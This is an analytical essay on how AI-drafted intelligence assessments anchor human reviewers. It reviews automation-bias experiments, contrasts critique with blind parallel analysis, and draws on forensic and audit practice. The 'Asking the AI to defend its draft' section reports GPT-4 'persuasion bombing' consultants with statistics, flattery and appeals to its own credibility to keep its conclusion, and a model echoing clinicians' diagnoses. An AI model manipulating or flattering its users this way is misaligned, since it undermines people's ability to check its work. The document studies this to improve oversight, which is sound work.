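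In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, so the AI made little or no difference. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or they may have anchored on their own first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

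The West Point study's rates of algorithm aversion, which would indicate even stronger distrust, are probably much too high. It reports aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice that contradicts one's first answer. But they count 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

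Overtrust and undertrust can both occur if people give advice much the same weight whatever its quality. A doctor who always moves halfway towards the AI's answer moves too little when the model is excellent and too far when it is mistaken. The pathologists adjusted for quality, but only partly. People may not notice when they give advice the wrong weight. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Reviewers may therefore answer honestly when asked whether a draft influenced them, but their answers won't show whether the influence did any harm.

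### What makes people move further

**Expertise.** The pathologists with more experience moved less. Their reliance on the AI averaged about 0.5 on Rosbach and colleagues' scale and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so the most experienced scored about 0.18 below the least. Experience protects less against anchors in some other work. Northcraft and Neale found in 1987 that a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations nearly as much as those of business students. Experts may resist anchors best when they can reach a firm answer of their own from what is in front of them. If so, experience would protect an analyst better on a familiar kind of satellite image than on a forecast of what a foreign leader will do.

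**Confidence.** Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their final estimates had relied on it more. Confidence also rose overall once pathologists could see the AI's figure. A reviewer's confident approval of an AI draft is therefore poor evidence that they reached its conclusion independently.

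In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI's verdict, and asked again. People who were already sure barely changed their estimate when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, they changed their estimate the most, moving further than people who had been unsure. This is partly because they had more room to move: someone who starts at 5% can rise by 95 points, and someone at 50% only by 50. The finding should still trouble anyone who relies on confident dissenters, because a red-team analyst who is certain that the draft is wrong is the person whose first opinion the agency most needs to hear.

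A ten-second countdown raised the weight that the pathologists gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, but the final estimates in those cases missed by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 otherwise. Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on machines. A ten-second limit is also very different from having to finish an assessment for a minister by the end of the day.

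**Track record.** Reviewers may be less likely to catch an AI's errors when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Dratsch and colleagues used this tendency by starting with ten correct suggestions. Bad experiences can have the opposite effect. A senior radiologist who advised on the study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that older detection software had let many colleagues down and that they might distrust AI as a result.

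**Several AIs that agree.** *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people made a prediction, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. When nearly all the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

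*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined AI advice that combined outputs from different types of data. People were more likely to follow the advice when the outputs agreed, although agreement gave no information about whether the advice was correct. Such outputs may come from the same underlying model and so share its errors. A draft assessment with a note that three AI agents have checked it could easily have the same effect on a human reviewer, especially if all three run on one model.

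### Warnings and disclaimers

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Courts in many US states use scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court has recommended wording for a warning to accompany these scores. Researchers tested similar wording on 225 online workers, who read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted which would reoffend. Workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, and those who saw the score and the warning were right 53.5% of the time. These differences could have been due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

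The warning evidently did not make people accurate, but this is weak evidence on whether warnings reduce anchoring. The scores had not significantly changed accuracy even without a warning, so there was little harm for one to undo. Participants were also told only that the scores might disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk, not which scores to distrust. In a follow-up, the researchers secretly raised or lowered the scores by up to three points on a ten-point scale. Participants' own ratings averaged 5.96 with the raised scores and 3.88 with the lowered ones, a gap a little over half as large as the one between the scores themselves. This is clear evidence of anchoring, but no group in the follow-up received a warning.

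More recent experiments are better tests. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how the AI had learned, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each verdict for people who were over and under 21. This information is far more useful than a general disclaimer, yet both groups showed the same patterns of movement. The doctors in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of training and still followed flawed recommendations. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the trained doctors might have done worse without the course.

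Warning West Point cadets that the source of the advice was "still undergoing testing" did change their behaviour. They changed their answers after only 4.6% of that advice, compared with 8.5% of the advice that supposedly came from a thoroughly tested source. The public hardly responded to the difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign that they match their trust to a system's reliability. That response was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label did not indicate which advice was right. Cadets who heeded the warning were less exposed to bad advice but also missed corrections from good advice.

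Warnings that apply equally to every draft can make reviewers more reluctant to accept what they read, but don't help them tell a good draft from a bad one. A note that a key judgement depends on a single unconfirmed intercept would at least give the reviewer something to check. More explanation from the AI is less promising, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

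### From images to written assessments

None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts on long written assessments. The cadets were the group most like analysts, but they were classifying aircraft in seconds. The doctors with written cases had the most similar task, but they spent about 12 minutes per case, while an analyst may have a day to review 20 pages based on dozens of reports.

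There are reasons to expect a long draft to influence reviewers more strongly. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can look at that part of the image, but an analyst who doubts a paragraph may have to request and read the original reports. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A long draft can also influence reviewers in ways these experiments did not measure. It sets the order of the questions and how much space each explanation gets, and a reviewer may accept both while disputing the conclusion.

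The frequency of errors also matters. The researchers made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions wrong, and gave half of the doctors flawed recommendations in 50% of cases. If an agency's AI produces one seriously wrong draft in 50, its reviewers will usually have read a long run of good drafts before they see a bad one. Those reviewers may well be less alert than the people in these experiments, given what Lyell and Coiera found about reliable systems. Experience may also protect analysts less than it protects radiologists, because a radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether a reading was right, while an analyst may wait years to find out or never learn at all.

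On the other hand, analysts have time to think and colleagues to consult, and their mistakes have real consequences. A long text also gives them more chances to notice an error, such as a date that conflicts with the report it cites. It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger. Until an agency has its own measurements, it would be reasonable to assume that a wrong draft will cause reviewers to get wrong between a tenth and a third of the judgements they would otherwise have got right. The results for the cadets and the public in the aircraft task roughly span that range, and the estimate for the doctors in Pakistan is just above it.

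## Why criticising an AI analysis is a different task from producing one

An agency that wants a second opinion on an AI's draft can ask someone to criticise the draft or to answer the same question from scratch. Criticism takes much less work, and the usual argument for relying on it is that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

Some kinds of work are easier to check than to produce. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a form that a proof checker (a program that tests each logical step) can read, a computer can usually confirm it quickly. A reviewer can also easily check a claim that a particular intercept mentions a shipment by reading the intercept. In both cases the reviewer can rely on something outside the draft and doesn't need to know how the author arrived at the claim. However, a proof checker only confirms that the proof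 establishes the theorem as written, so somebody still has to decide whether that is the theorem they wanted.

A reviewer can't check a strategic assessment against an outcome that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a country will attack its neighbour before spring. Waiting until spring would be too late, and the outcome might not show whether the assessment was right, since an attack would not refute an assessment that put the chance at 20%. The reviewer can open each cited report and check whether each step follows, but this won't reveal what the assessment left out.

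In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check answers they could not have produced. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants who had seen only its answers were right on 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer it gave.

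Participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research meant to test them. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. But many treated finding no contradicting information as support for the answer. In one case where Option B was correct, a participant who grew more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

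The participants were non-experts facing deliberately hard questions, and an analyst who has covered a country for ten years is much better placed to judge a draft about it. The result applies more directly to subjects on which an agency has too few specialists, where it may be most tempted to let AI write the first draft. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision and to gain when it was to create something. Approving a draft is a decision, but the gains came from creating something with an AI's help, so they are not direct evidence about analysts who draft without it.

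### What criticism does well

The case for criticism is still strong. If a fresh analysis takes three days and a critical reading takes half a day, one analyst can criticise six drafts in the time it takes to redo one. The critic can also spend all of that half-day on the two paragraphs that the conclusion depends on, whereas someone who starts afresh has to work through the uncontroversial parts too.

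A critic can also find mistakes that an analyst starting from scratch never sees. If a draft misquotes an intercept, an analyst who works only from the intercept may never learn of the error, and the agency could publish the draft with the misquotation in it.

The value of criticism depends on the kind of mistake in the draft. The simplest is a false statement, such as a wrong date or a claim attributed to a report that does not contain it. In a weak inference, the facts are right but the conclusion does not follow from them. A draft may also omit a hypothesis that would explain the facts better, or evidence that its author never retrieved or chose not to use. It may also answer a badly framed question, for instance by estimating the date of an attack before anyone has established that the country intends to attack.

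A careful reader can find false statements and weak inferences in the draft itself. To notice a missing hypothesis or report, the reviewer has to compare the draft with something outside it, such as their own knowledge of the subject or their own search of the files. A badly framed question usually appears at the top of the draft, but it looks reasonable because the rest of the draft answers it. Good writing makes both omissions and bad framing harder to notice. A draft that gives three explanations a paragraph each and rejects two looks complete even if it leaves out a fourth.

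### Reviewers checking an AI's figures

Even when a mistake is on the page, reviewers find some kinds much more easily than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, with the table shown next to the figure. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

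Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. One correct figure also required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The experiment used just ten tables, so these percentages depend heavily on which tables the researchers chose. Still, the difference is large and fits the earlier distinction. Anyone can catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch the rule-based errors, participants had to work out the right figure themselves.

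The researchers also varied what participants had to do when they flagged a figure as wrong. Half only had to click "incorrect", while the others also had to enter the correct value. Those who had to enter a value flagged fewer figures, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Overall, they were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but this group still flagged fewer figures.

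An agency that requires critics to write an alternative key judgement with every objection will probably face a similar trade-off, receiving fewer idle objections and losing some good ones from people who sensed a problem but could not yet give the right answer. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct those the first group flags. Another option is to require a written answer from everyone, including those who approve, so that approving no longer saves work. However, reviewers could copy the AI's answer from the screen.

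Participants who had expressed more sceptical views of AI a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. But the experiment favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong and someone who flagged every figure would have been right 57% of the time. If an agency's AI is right nine times out of ten, an analyst who habitually objects will raise mostly false alarms.

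Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made much difference. No group did the task without suggestions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have read the tables better on their own. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that found people make more systematic mistakes after seeing suggestions and more random ones when unaided. This matters for an independent check because random mistakes are less likely to coincide with the AI's.

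### Causes missing from a list

The best-known evidence on omissions comes from experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers sort the possible causes of a system's failure into branches, to show why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the full tree as having six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

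Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. One version left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". If those who saw the shorter tree had noticed what was missing, they should have attributed 46.8% to that category, because it now included the removed causes. Instead, the share only about doubled. Roughly four-fifths of the failures that should have moved to "all other problems" went to the three remaining branches.

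The instructions had told everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students therefore knew the list was incomplete and had a place to record what it left out, but they still did not think of the missing causes. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

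The order and division of a list can also matter. The abstract of the original paper, reprinted as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), *Fault Trees*, reports that a cause seemed more important when the fault tree split it into two branches. Similarly, an AI draft that splits its favoured explanation into two headings could make that explanation seem more likely without adding any evidence.

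Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people underestimated the likelihood of causes left off a fault tree in large part because those causes did not come to mind easily. Ambiguous categories added to the problem, since people could place the same fault under more than one branch. The study also tested whether trust in the tree played a role, since people might reasonably assume that whoever drew it had included every important cause and that anything left over must be rare. Changing the story participants heard about the tree's origin showed that none of the underestimation came from such trust. If this also holds for written assessments, telling reviewers not to trust an AI's list of hypotheses will do little to help them think of the missing one.

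In memory experiments, too, people who study a list of words and then see some of them as reminders usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminders. Thinking of a new hypothesis differs from remembering a word, but a reviewer with relevant experience often has to remember a similar case to do it. Three hypotheses in a draft could make a fourth harder to recall.

Intelligence agencies have long known that analysts settle too early on one explanation. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a CIA book on analysis, sets out a method that requires the analyst to explicitly identify all the reasonable explanations and compare them. If an AI supplies the explanations and a reviewer carefully compares each with the evidence, the result will look rigorous but can only favour an explanation on the AI's list.

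*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, 2023) summarises a mathematical version of this problem. An algorithm narrows a large set, such as 500 job applications, to a shortlist, and a person picks from it. If the person's ranking follows the algorithm's, the two together can never do better than the more accurate of them would alone, however accurate the person is and however long the shortlist. If their rankings are independent and they are equally accurate, showing the person the algorithm's top two choices always improves the result. The person in this model can choose only from the shortlist, whereas real reviewers can add a hypothesis. The fault-tree experiments suggest they will do so much less often than they should.

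### Asking the AI to defend its draft

A reviewer who doubts a draft may start by questioning the AI that wrote it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick, examined what happened when management consultants did this. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 are probably those who tried to check GPT-4's output.

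When consultants asked for justification or pointed out inconsistencies, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, complimented them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mixture of arguments and appeals to its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the output included large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm users. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing".

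Walsh describes what GPT-4 wrote, but not how many consultants gave way or how many would otherwise have reached a better answer. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4's replies may have supported a reasonable recommendation, which is a fair objection to the claim that they led people away from the truth. The objection is less reassuring for intelligence work, where reviewers also lack a known answer and so cannot easily tell a sound defence from a merely fluent one.

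A reviewer can't learn much about whether a chatbot's draft is right from whether the chatbot defends it or backs down. A chatbot should defend a correct draft against a bad objection, but it may defend a wrong conclusion just as readily. It may also give in too easily. In the medical trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model that answered after a clinician often repeated the clinician's diagnoses.

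Large experiments on political persuasion help explain why more data might persuade a reviewer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 participants each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. The Decoder reports that models that presented a lot of facts and evidence were 27% more convincing than models with a basic prompt. Each additional factual statement moved opinion by 0.3 percentage points on average. An assessment is often dense with facts too, although it isn't meant to persuade in this way, and a reviewer who asks for more support will get a denser one.

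Recchia and colleagues found weak evidence of the same problem when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help. On factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Harder questions probably take more messages, so this doesn't show that longer conversations did harm, but it does suggest that the people who did well didn't succeed by questioning the chatbot at length. Recchia and colleagues think many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

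The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat. For an analyst, this means opening the original report instead of asking the AI whether it summarised the report correctly.

### AI critics

They also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output and raise counterarguments. Such a critic does not get tired and can check every citation in a 20-page draft, but in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues it did not make the human reviewers better.

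Half of the study's 106 participants received six questions with each answer, generated by GPT-4 to help them test it. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but the group with the questions moved less far towards its right ones. The questions seem to have made participants doubt good answers without helping them spot bad ones. This result was exploratory, and the overall disadvantage appeared only in the first of two waves of participants, so it may not recur.

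The questions were part of the problem. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that, on average, only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was 55% for questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants had about 20 minutes, so an unhelpful question took time they could have spent on a better one.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who discussed hard questions with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Others who also saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not measurably different from the AI alone. Arguments for both sides may be more useful than a defence of one, but only if the right answer is among the options.

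Both experiments used models from 2023, and a current model would probably write better questions. But as models get better at criticism, they usually get better at drafting too. The remaining mistakes are then harder to find, and a reviewer has to beat the even higher score that comes from simply accepting the draft.

False alarms also add up quickly in a long document. Suppose a draft makes 50 claims, two of them wrong, and an AI critic flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. It will raise about six flags on average, and three out of four will be false alarms. Checking six claims is much quicker than checking 50, so the list may help a reviewer who has a whole day, but one who has only an hour may learn to dismiss the flags. And since AI models often share errors, the critic may well miss the claims that the drafter got wrong.

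An AI critic could help most with finding omissions, since it can suggest 20 alternative hypotheses in seconds. Many will be irrelevant, but a reviewer can discard those faster than they could have thought of the good ones. The new list may still have gaps, and a reader may be even less likely to suspect them in a list of 20 than in a list of three.

### An assessment with six mistakes

Imagine that a minister asks whether the country of Norland will invade its neighbour Estmark before winter. The minister wants to know because supply ships use Estmark's island port and may need to leave. An AI produces this draft:

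> Norland will probably not invade Estmark before winter. Satellite images show that 12 of the 20 battalions near the border have returned to barracks. Two separate sources report that the soldiers have gone home for the harvest. Norland has also cancelled its autumn exercise, which shows that its leaders have given up any plan to use force. The remaining battalions are too few to take Estmark's capital. The withdrawal is unlikely to be a deception, because Norland has moved no field hospitals towards the border.

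Norland is in fact preparing to seize the island port from the sea. The table compares a critic, who reads the draft and opens the reports it cites, with an analyst, who starts from the minister's concern about the ships and searches the files without seeing the draft.

| Mistake | Kind | Critic of the draft | Fresh analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image report counts 9 returning battalions, not 12 | False statement | Finds it by opening the report | Uses the right number but never learns of the mistake |
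| Both sources heard about the leave from the same railway clerk | Weak inference | Finds it by tracing the sources | Could make the same mistake |
| A cancelled exercise does not show that leaders have given up using force | Weak inference | Finds it by reading closely | Could make the same mistake |
| Norland could take the port without invading the mainland | Missing hypothesis | Probably misses it | Probably considers it |
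| Norland's navy has hired three civilian ferries | Missing evidence | Misses it, because the draft cites no shipping reports | Finds it if the search includes shipping |
| The question covers invasion, but the ships are at risk from any attack on the port | Badly framed question | Probably accepts the question | Avoids it by starting from the ships |

The critic corrects the draft well. It now gives the right number of battalions, treats the two sources as one, and says only that the cancelled exercise may be a good sign. Its main conclusion is unchanged and turns out to be true, since Norland does not invade the mainland. After reading this well-sourced assessment, the minister leaves the ships in port.

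A good red-team analyst might still ask what else Norland could do. But an analyst who puts the draft aside, lists Norland's options and searches for evidence on each is producing a new analysis, not criticising the draft, and has already read that the danger lies at the land border. An analyst who hasn't read the draft has a better chance of finding the ferries, but will still miss them if they and the AI both search only for reports about Norland's army.

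## How to run a blind parallel analysis

In a blind parallel analysis, analysts record their own answer to the question before they read the AI's. Forensic examiners and auditors already use similar methods. A serious fingerprint misidentification in 2004 did much to shape the forensic version.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer search produced a list of similar prints. An FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A retired examiner working on contract, who knew the first examiner's conclusion, verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed both results and agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, and the FBI withdrew the match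 only after Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian named Daoud.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* concluded that features of Mayfield's clear print had influenced how the examiners read the blurred print from the bag. Green listed 15 matching details. Five of them did not correspond to anything on Daoud's finger, and there was no evidence that Green had noticed any of those five before seeing Mayfield's print.

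Part of Green's earlier opinion is on record because Green had entered some details from the blurred print to run the computer search. Those details included six of the 15, each classified as a ridge that ended or a ridge that split. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed four of those six classifications, and three of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Nobody could have measured this if Green had not entered the details first.

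It is less certain that knowing Green's conclusion misled the people who checked it. The FBI asked seven outside experts to review the case, and they described the later examinations as "tainted". The Inspector General's office did not find enough evidence to conclude that. Massey had left no notes and declined an interview, and other witnesses described his examination as careful. Wieners admitted that respect for Green and Massey had biased the final review, but he was not the formal verifier.

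The office also gave weight to the fact that Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, made the same mistake. Moses had no FBI colleagues to please, so his error is good evidence that workplace pressure was not the whole explanation. It is much weaker evidence against anchoring, because he also knew the FBI's conclusion. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

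Even a blind examiner might have made this error, because the two prints were unusually alike. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General points out that a search of a huge database finds the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. An AI that searches thousands of satellite images for a missile store will likewise find the harmless buildings that look most like one.

The FBI's checks rarely produced a disagreement. Wieners, unit chief since 2001, had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This may be because the examiners were very careful or because the verifiers caught few of their mistakes.

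A study of firearms examiners suggests that knowing a colleague's conclusion discourages disagreement. According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, the odds that an examiner would disagree were five times higher when the examiner did not know the colleague's conclusion. The difference was larger when the colleague had higher professional status. The study used real cases, in which the right answer is often unknown, so more disagreement does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. But the paper also describes a proficiency test, in which the organisers knew the right answer. An examiner wrongly declared a match, and a colleague who verified the result "independently, but not blinded" agreed.

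Forensic scientists use a remedy called sequential unmasking. *Sequential Unmasking* reproduces the 2008 letter that proposed it for DNA evidence, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains the later "linear" version. Examiners study the trace from the crime scene and describe its features before they see any sample from the suspect. They may revise their description afterwards only within limits, and they document each change. In an intelligence agency, analysts following the same procedure would study the original reports and images and describe what they found before seeing the AI's draft.

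### Fix the question in writing

Suppose Norland, the invented country from the earlier example, has signed a treaty requiring it to declare every site where it keeps medium-range missiles. Satellite images show a new hall with a very wide door at Tarn Quarry, which Norland has not declared. An AI estimates an 85% chance that the hall contains missiles, and the agency wants two analysts, Adeyemi and Brandt, to judge the matter blind.

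The first step is to write down the question, ideally before the AI starts work, so that people and AI work from the same wording. If the AI has already finished, someone who has not read its draft should write the question from the decision-maker's original request.

The agency can ask an open question, such as what Norland is using the hall for, or a narrow one, such as whether it had at least one complete medium-range missile there on 1 March. A narrow question gives probabilities that the agency can compare. It also prevents false disagreements, such as when one analyst counts an empty canister as a missile and another doesn't. However, it mentions missiles, and an analyst who has just read the word may be slow to think of quarry machinery. The agency can get most of the benefits of both by asking the open question first and the narrow one only after the analysts have written down their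 explanations.

### Assemble the evidence without the AI

The AI's choice of evidence can also influence the analysts, so a person who has not seen the draft should gather the material. The analysts should get original reports and images, not AI summaries.

That person can collect the original documents the AI used or search the files again. When everyone has the same documents, any disagreement comes from how the people and the AI interpreted them, so it is easier to explain. A new search costs more but might find something the AI missed, as the search for shipping reports did with Norland's ferries. It is probably worth the money for a question as serious as a treaty violation. The AI's original sources may be enough for a routine question, as long as the decision-maker knows the check did not cover the choice of evidence.

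If there are far more reports than anyone can read, a researcher can search by place, date and keyword, and read a random sample of what the search left out. This will miss things that a good AI search would find, but that is tolerable because the analysts will later see the AI's analysis, which covers them.

The order in which analysts see the material also matters. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded form of sequential unmasking, in which experts start with the evidence that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective who watches camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said. Adeyemi and Brandt would start with the satellite images and only later read an informer's report that calls the hall a missile store.

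In practice, nobody starts without preconceptions. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it remains unclear how crime-scene investigators could apply the method, and analysts have a similar difficulty. Someone who has covered Norland for ten years already has opinions about whether it cheats on treaties. An agency can't remove that background and shouldn't want to, since it is the reason for asking a specialist, but it can easily withhold an AI draft.

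### Choose analysts who have not seen the AI's work

In a small office, the best specialist on Norland may already have read the draft. That person can criticise it, while someone less expert who has not read it does the blind analysis. A missile engineer from another department might do this well.

One analyst is enough for a blind analysis. A second adds to the cost but shows how much informed people differ on the question. If Adeyemi and Brandt were 50 points apart, a 30-point gap between either of them and the AI would be unremarkable.

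Whoever picks the analysts can bias the result even if every other step works. The best-known example is a 1976 American exercise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that official estimates understated Soviet progress on strategic weapons. It persuaded the director of central intelligence, George Bush, to let outside experts analyse the same data as the government's own analysts. The government's analysts became known as the A Team. The outside experts, known as the B Team, worked in three groups, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.

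The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the two sides had drafted their studies independently, with only occasional contact. Yet it judged that the outcome of the group on Soviet objectives was "predetermined" because the members chosen for it represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". The technical groups did better, with give-and-take between the two sides.

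Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He thought the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that nobody could assess the quality of the two analyses without asking which was right, a question the committee had deliberately avoided.

Moynihan's argument is a good one for a red team but not for a blind parallel analysis. People picked because they expect the worst of the Soviet Union may be correct in their gloomy conclusion, but they would have reached it whatever the evidence showed. The group on Soviet objectives also strayed from the agreed plan, which was to produce alternatives to some of the 1976 estimates. The committee complains that the group spent much of its effort criticising much earlier ones.

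An agency can draw analysts by lot from a list of qualified people. This is hard to manipulate but may produce two analysts with the same outlook, so I would not rely on it when choosing only two. The agency can instead deliberately choose people who have disagreed in the past, as long as the person choosing doesn't know the AI's conclusion. For Tarn Quarry, one analyst might be known for suspecting Norland and the other for giving it the benefit of the doubt.

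### Lock a dated record

Before they see the AI's work or talk to each other, Adeyemi and Brandt each write down an answer, a probability, the main evidence, the other explanations they considered and what would change their mind. Somebody else stores both dated records in a form that neither analyst can edit.

Adeyemi puts the chance of missiles at 40%. The hall is big enough for a missile transporter, but the fence is ordinary and there are no guard posts. The hall could instead hold quarry machinery or conventional ammunition. Adeyemi would raise the estimate given evidence that the hall had climate control, which missiles in long storage need, or that soldiers from a missile brigade had visited. Brandt puts the chance at 55%, mainly because lorries arrive only at night, and would change that figure if the lorries belonged to the quarry company.

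The last item is very useful later, although analysts in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. A large change of mind is reasonable if Adeyemi named climate control in advance and the AI's draft reports it, but it needs more explanation if the draft contains nothing that Adeyemi had named.

The record can be a one-page form or a full assessment. A form takes perhaps half an hour once the analysis is done, and people are more likely to complete it. A full assessment lets people compare the reasoning line by line but doubles the writing. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers forensic laboratories a worksheet for sequential unmasking, which an agency could adapt.

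After the Mayfield case, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* recommended that examiners record the features they see before making a detailed comparison. It suggested that they could wait until a quick look had turned up a promising candidate, then put that print aside and write their notes. This would save a lot of work because most computer searches lead nowhere, but the examiner would already have seen the candidate's print before writing the notes. An agency that wants to reserve blind analysis for important drafts should therefore have someone other than the analysts screen the drafts.

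Unlike forensic examiners, auditors set a limit on how large a difference they will accept without investigating. Under PCAOB's *AS 2305*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of American public companies, an auditor can test a company's figure by estimating what it should be. For example, the auditor might estimate a retailer's sales from its floor space. When planning the test, the auditor decides how far the company's figure may differ from this expectation. The auditor then investigates any larger difference and documents the expectation and the result. Managers may explain a difference, but the auditor should ordinarily look for other evidence to support the explanation.

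The standard notes that such comparisons can reveal omissions, which are hard to find by checking the entries a company did record. A blind analysis can likewise reveal what a draft left out, which is hard to find by criticizing the draft. The standard also warns that comparisons alone are not well suited to detecting fraud, because managers may also have manipulated the figures used to form the expectation. A blind analysis has the same weakness when the evidence it relies on was planted.

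Auditing is only a loose precedent for blind parallel analysis, because the standard does not require auditors to form their expectation before seeing the company's figure. In June 2024 the board proposed a replacement that would forbid "circular auditing", in which auditors use the company's figure to build their expectation, according to PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*. Auditors could still see the figure beforehand under the proposal.

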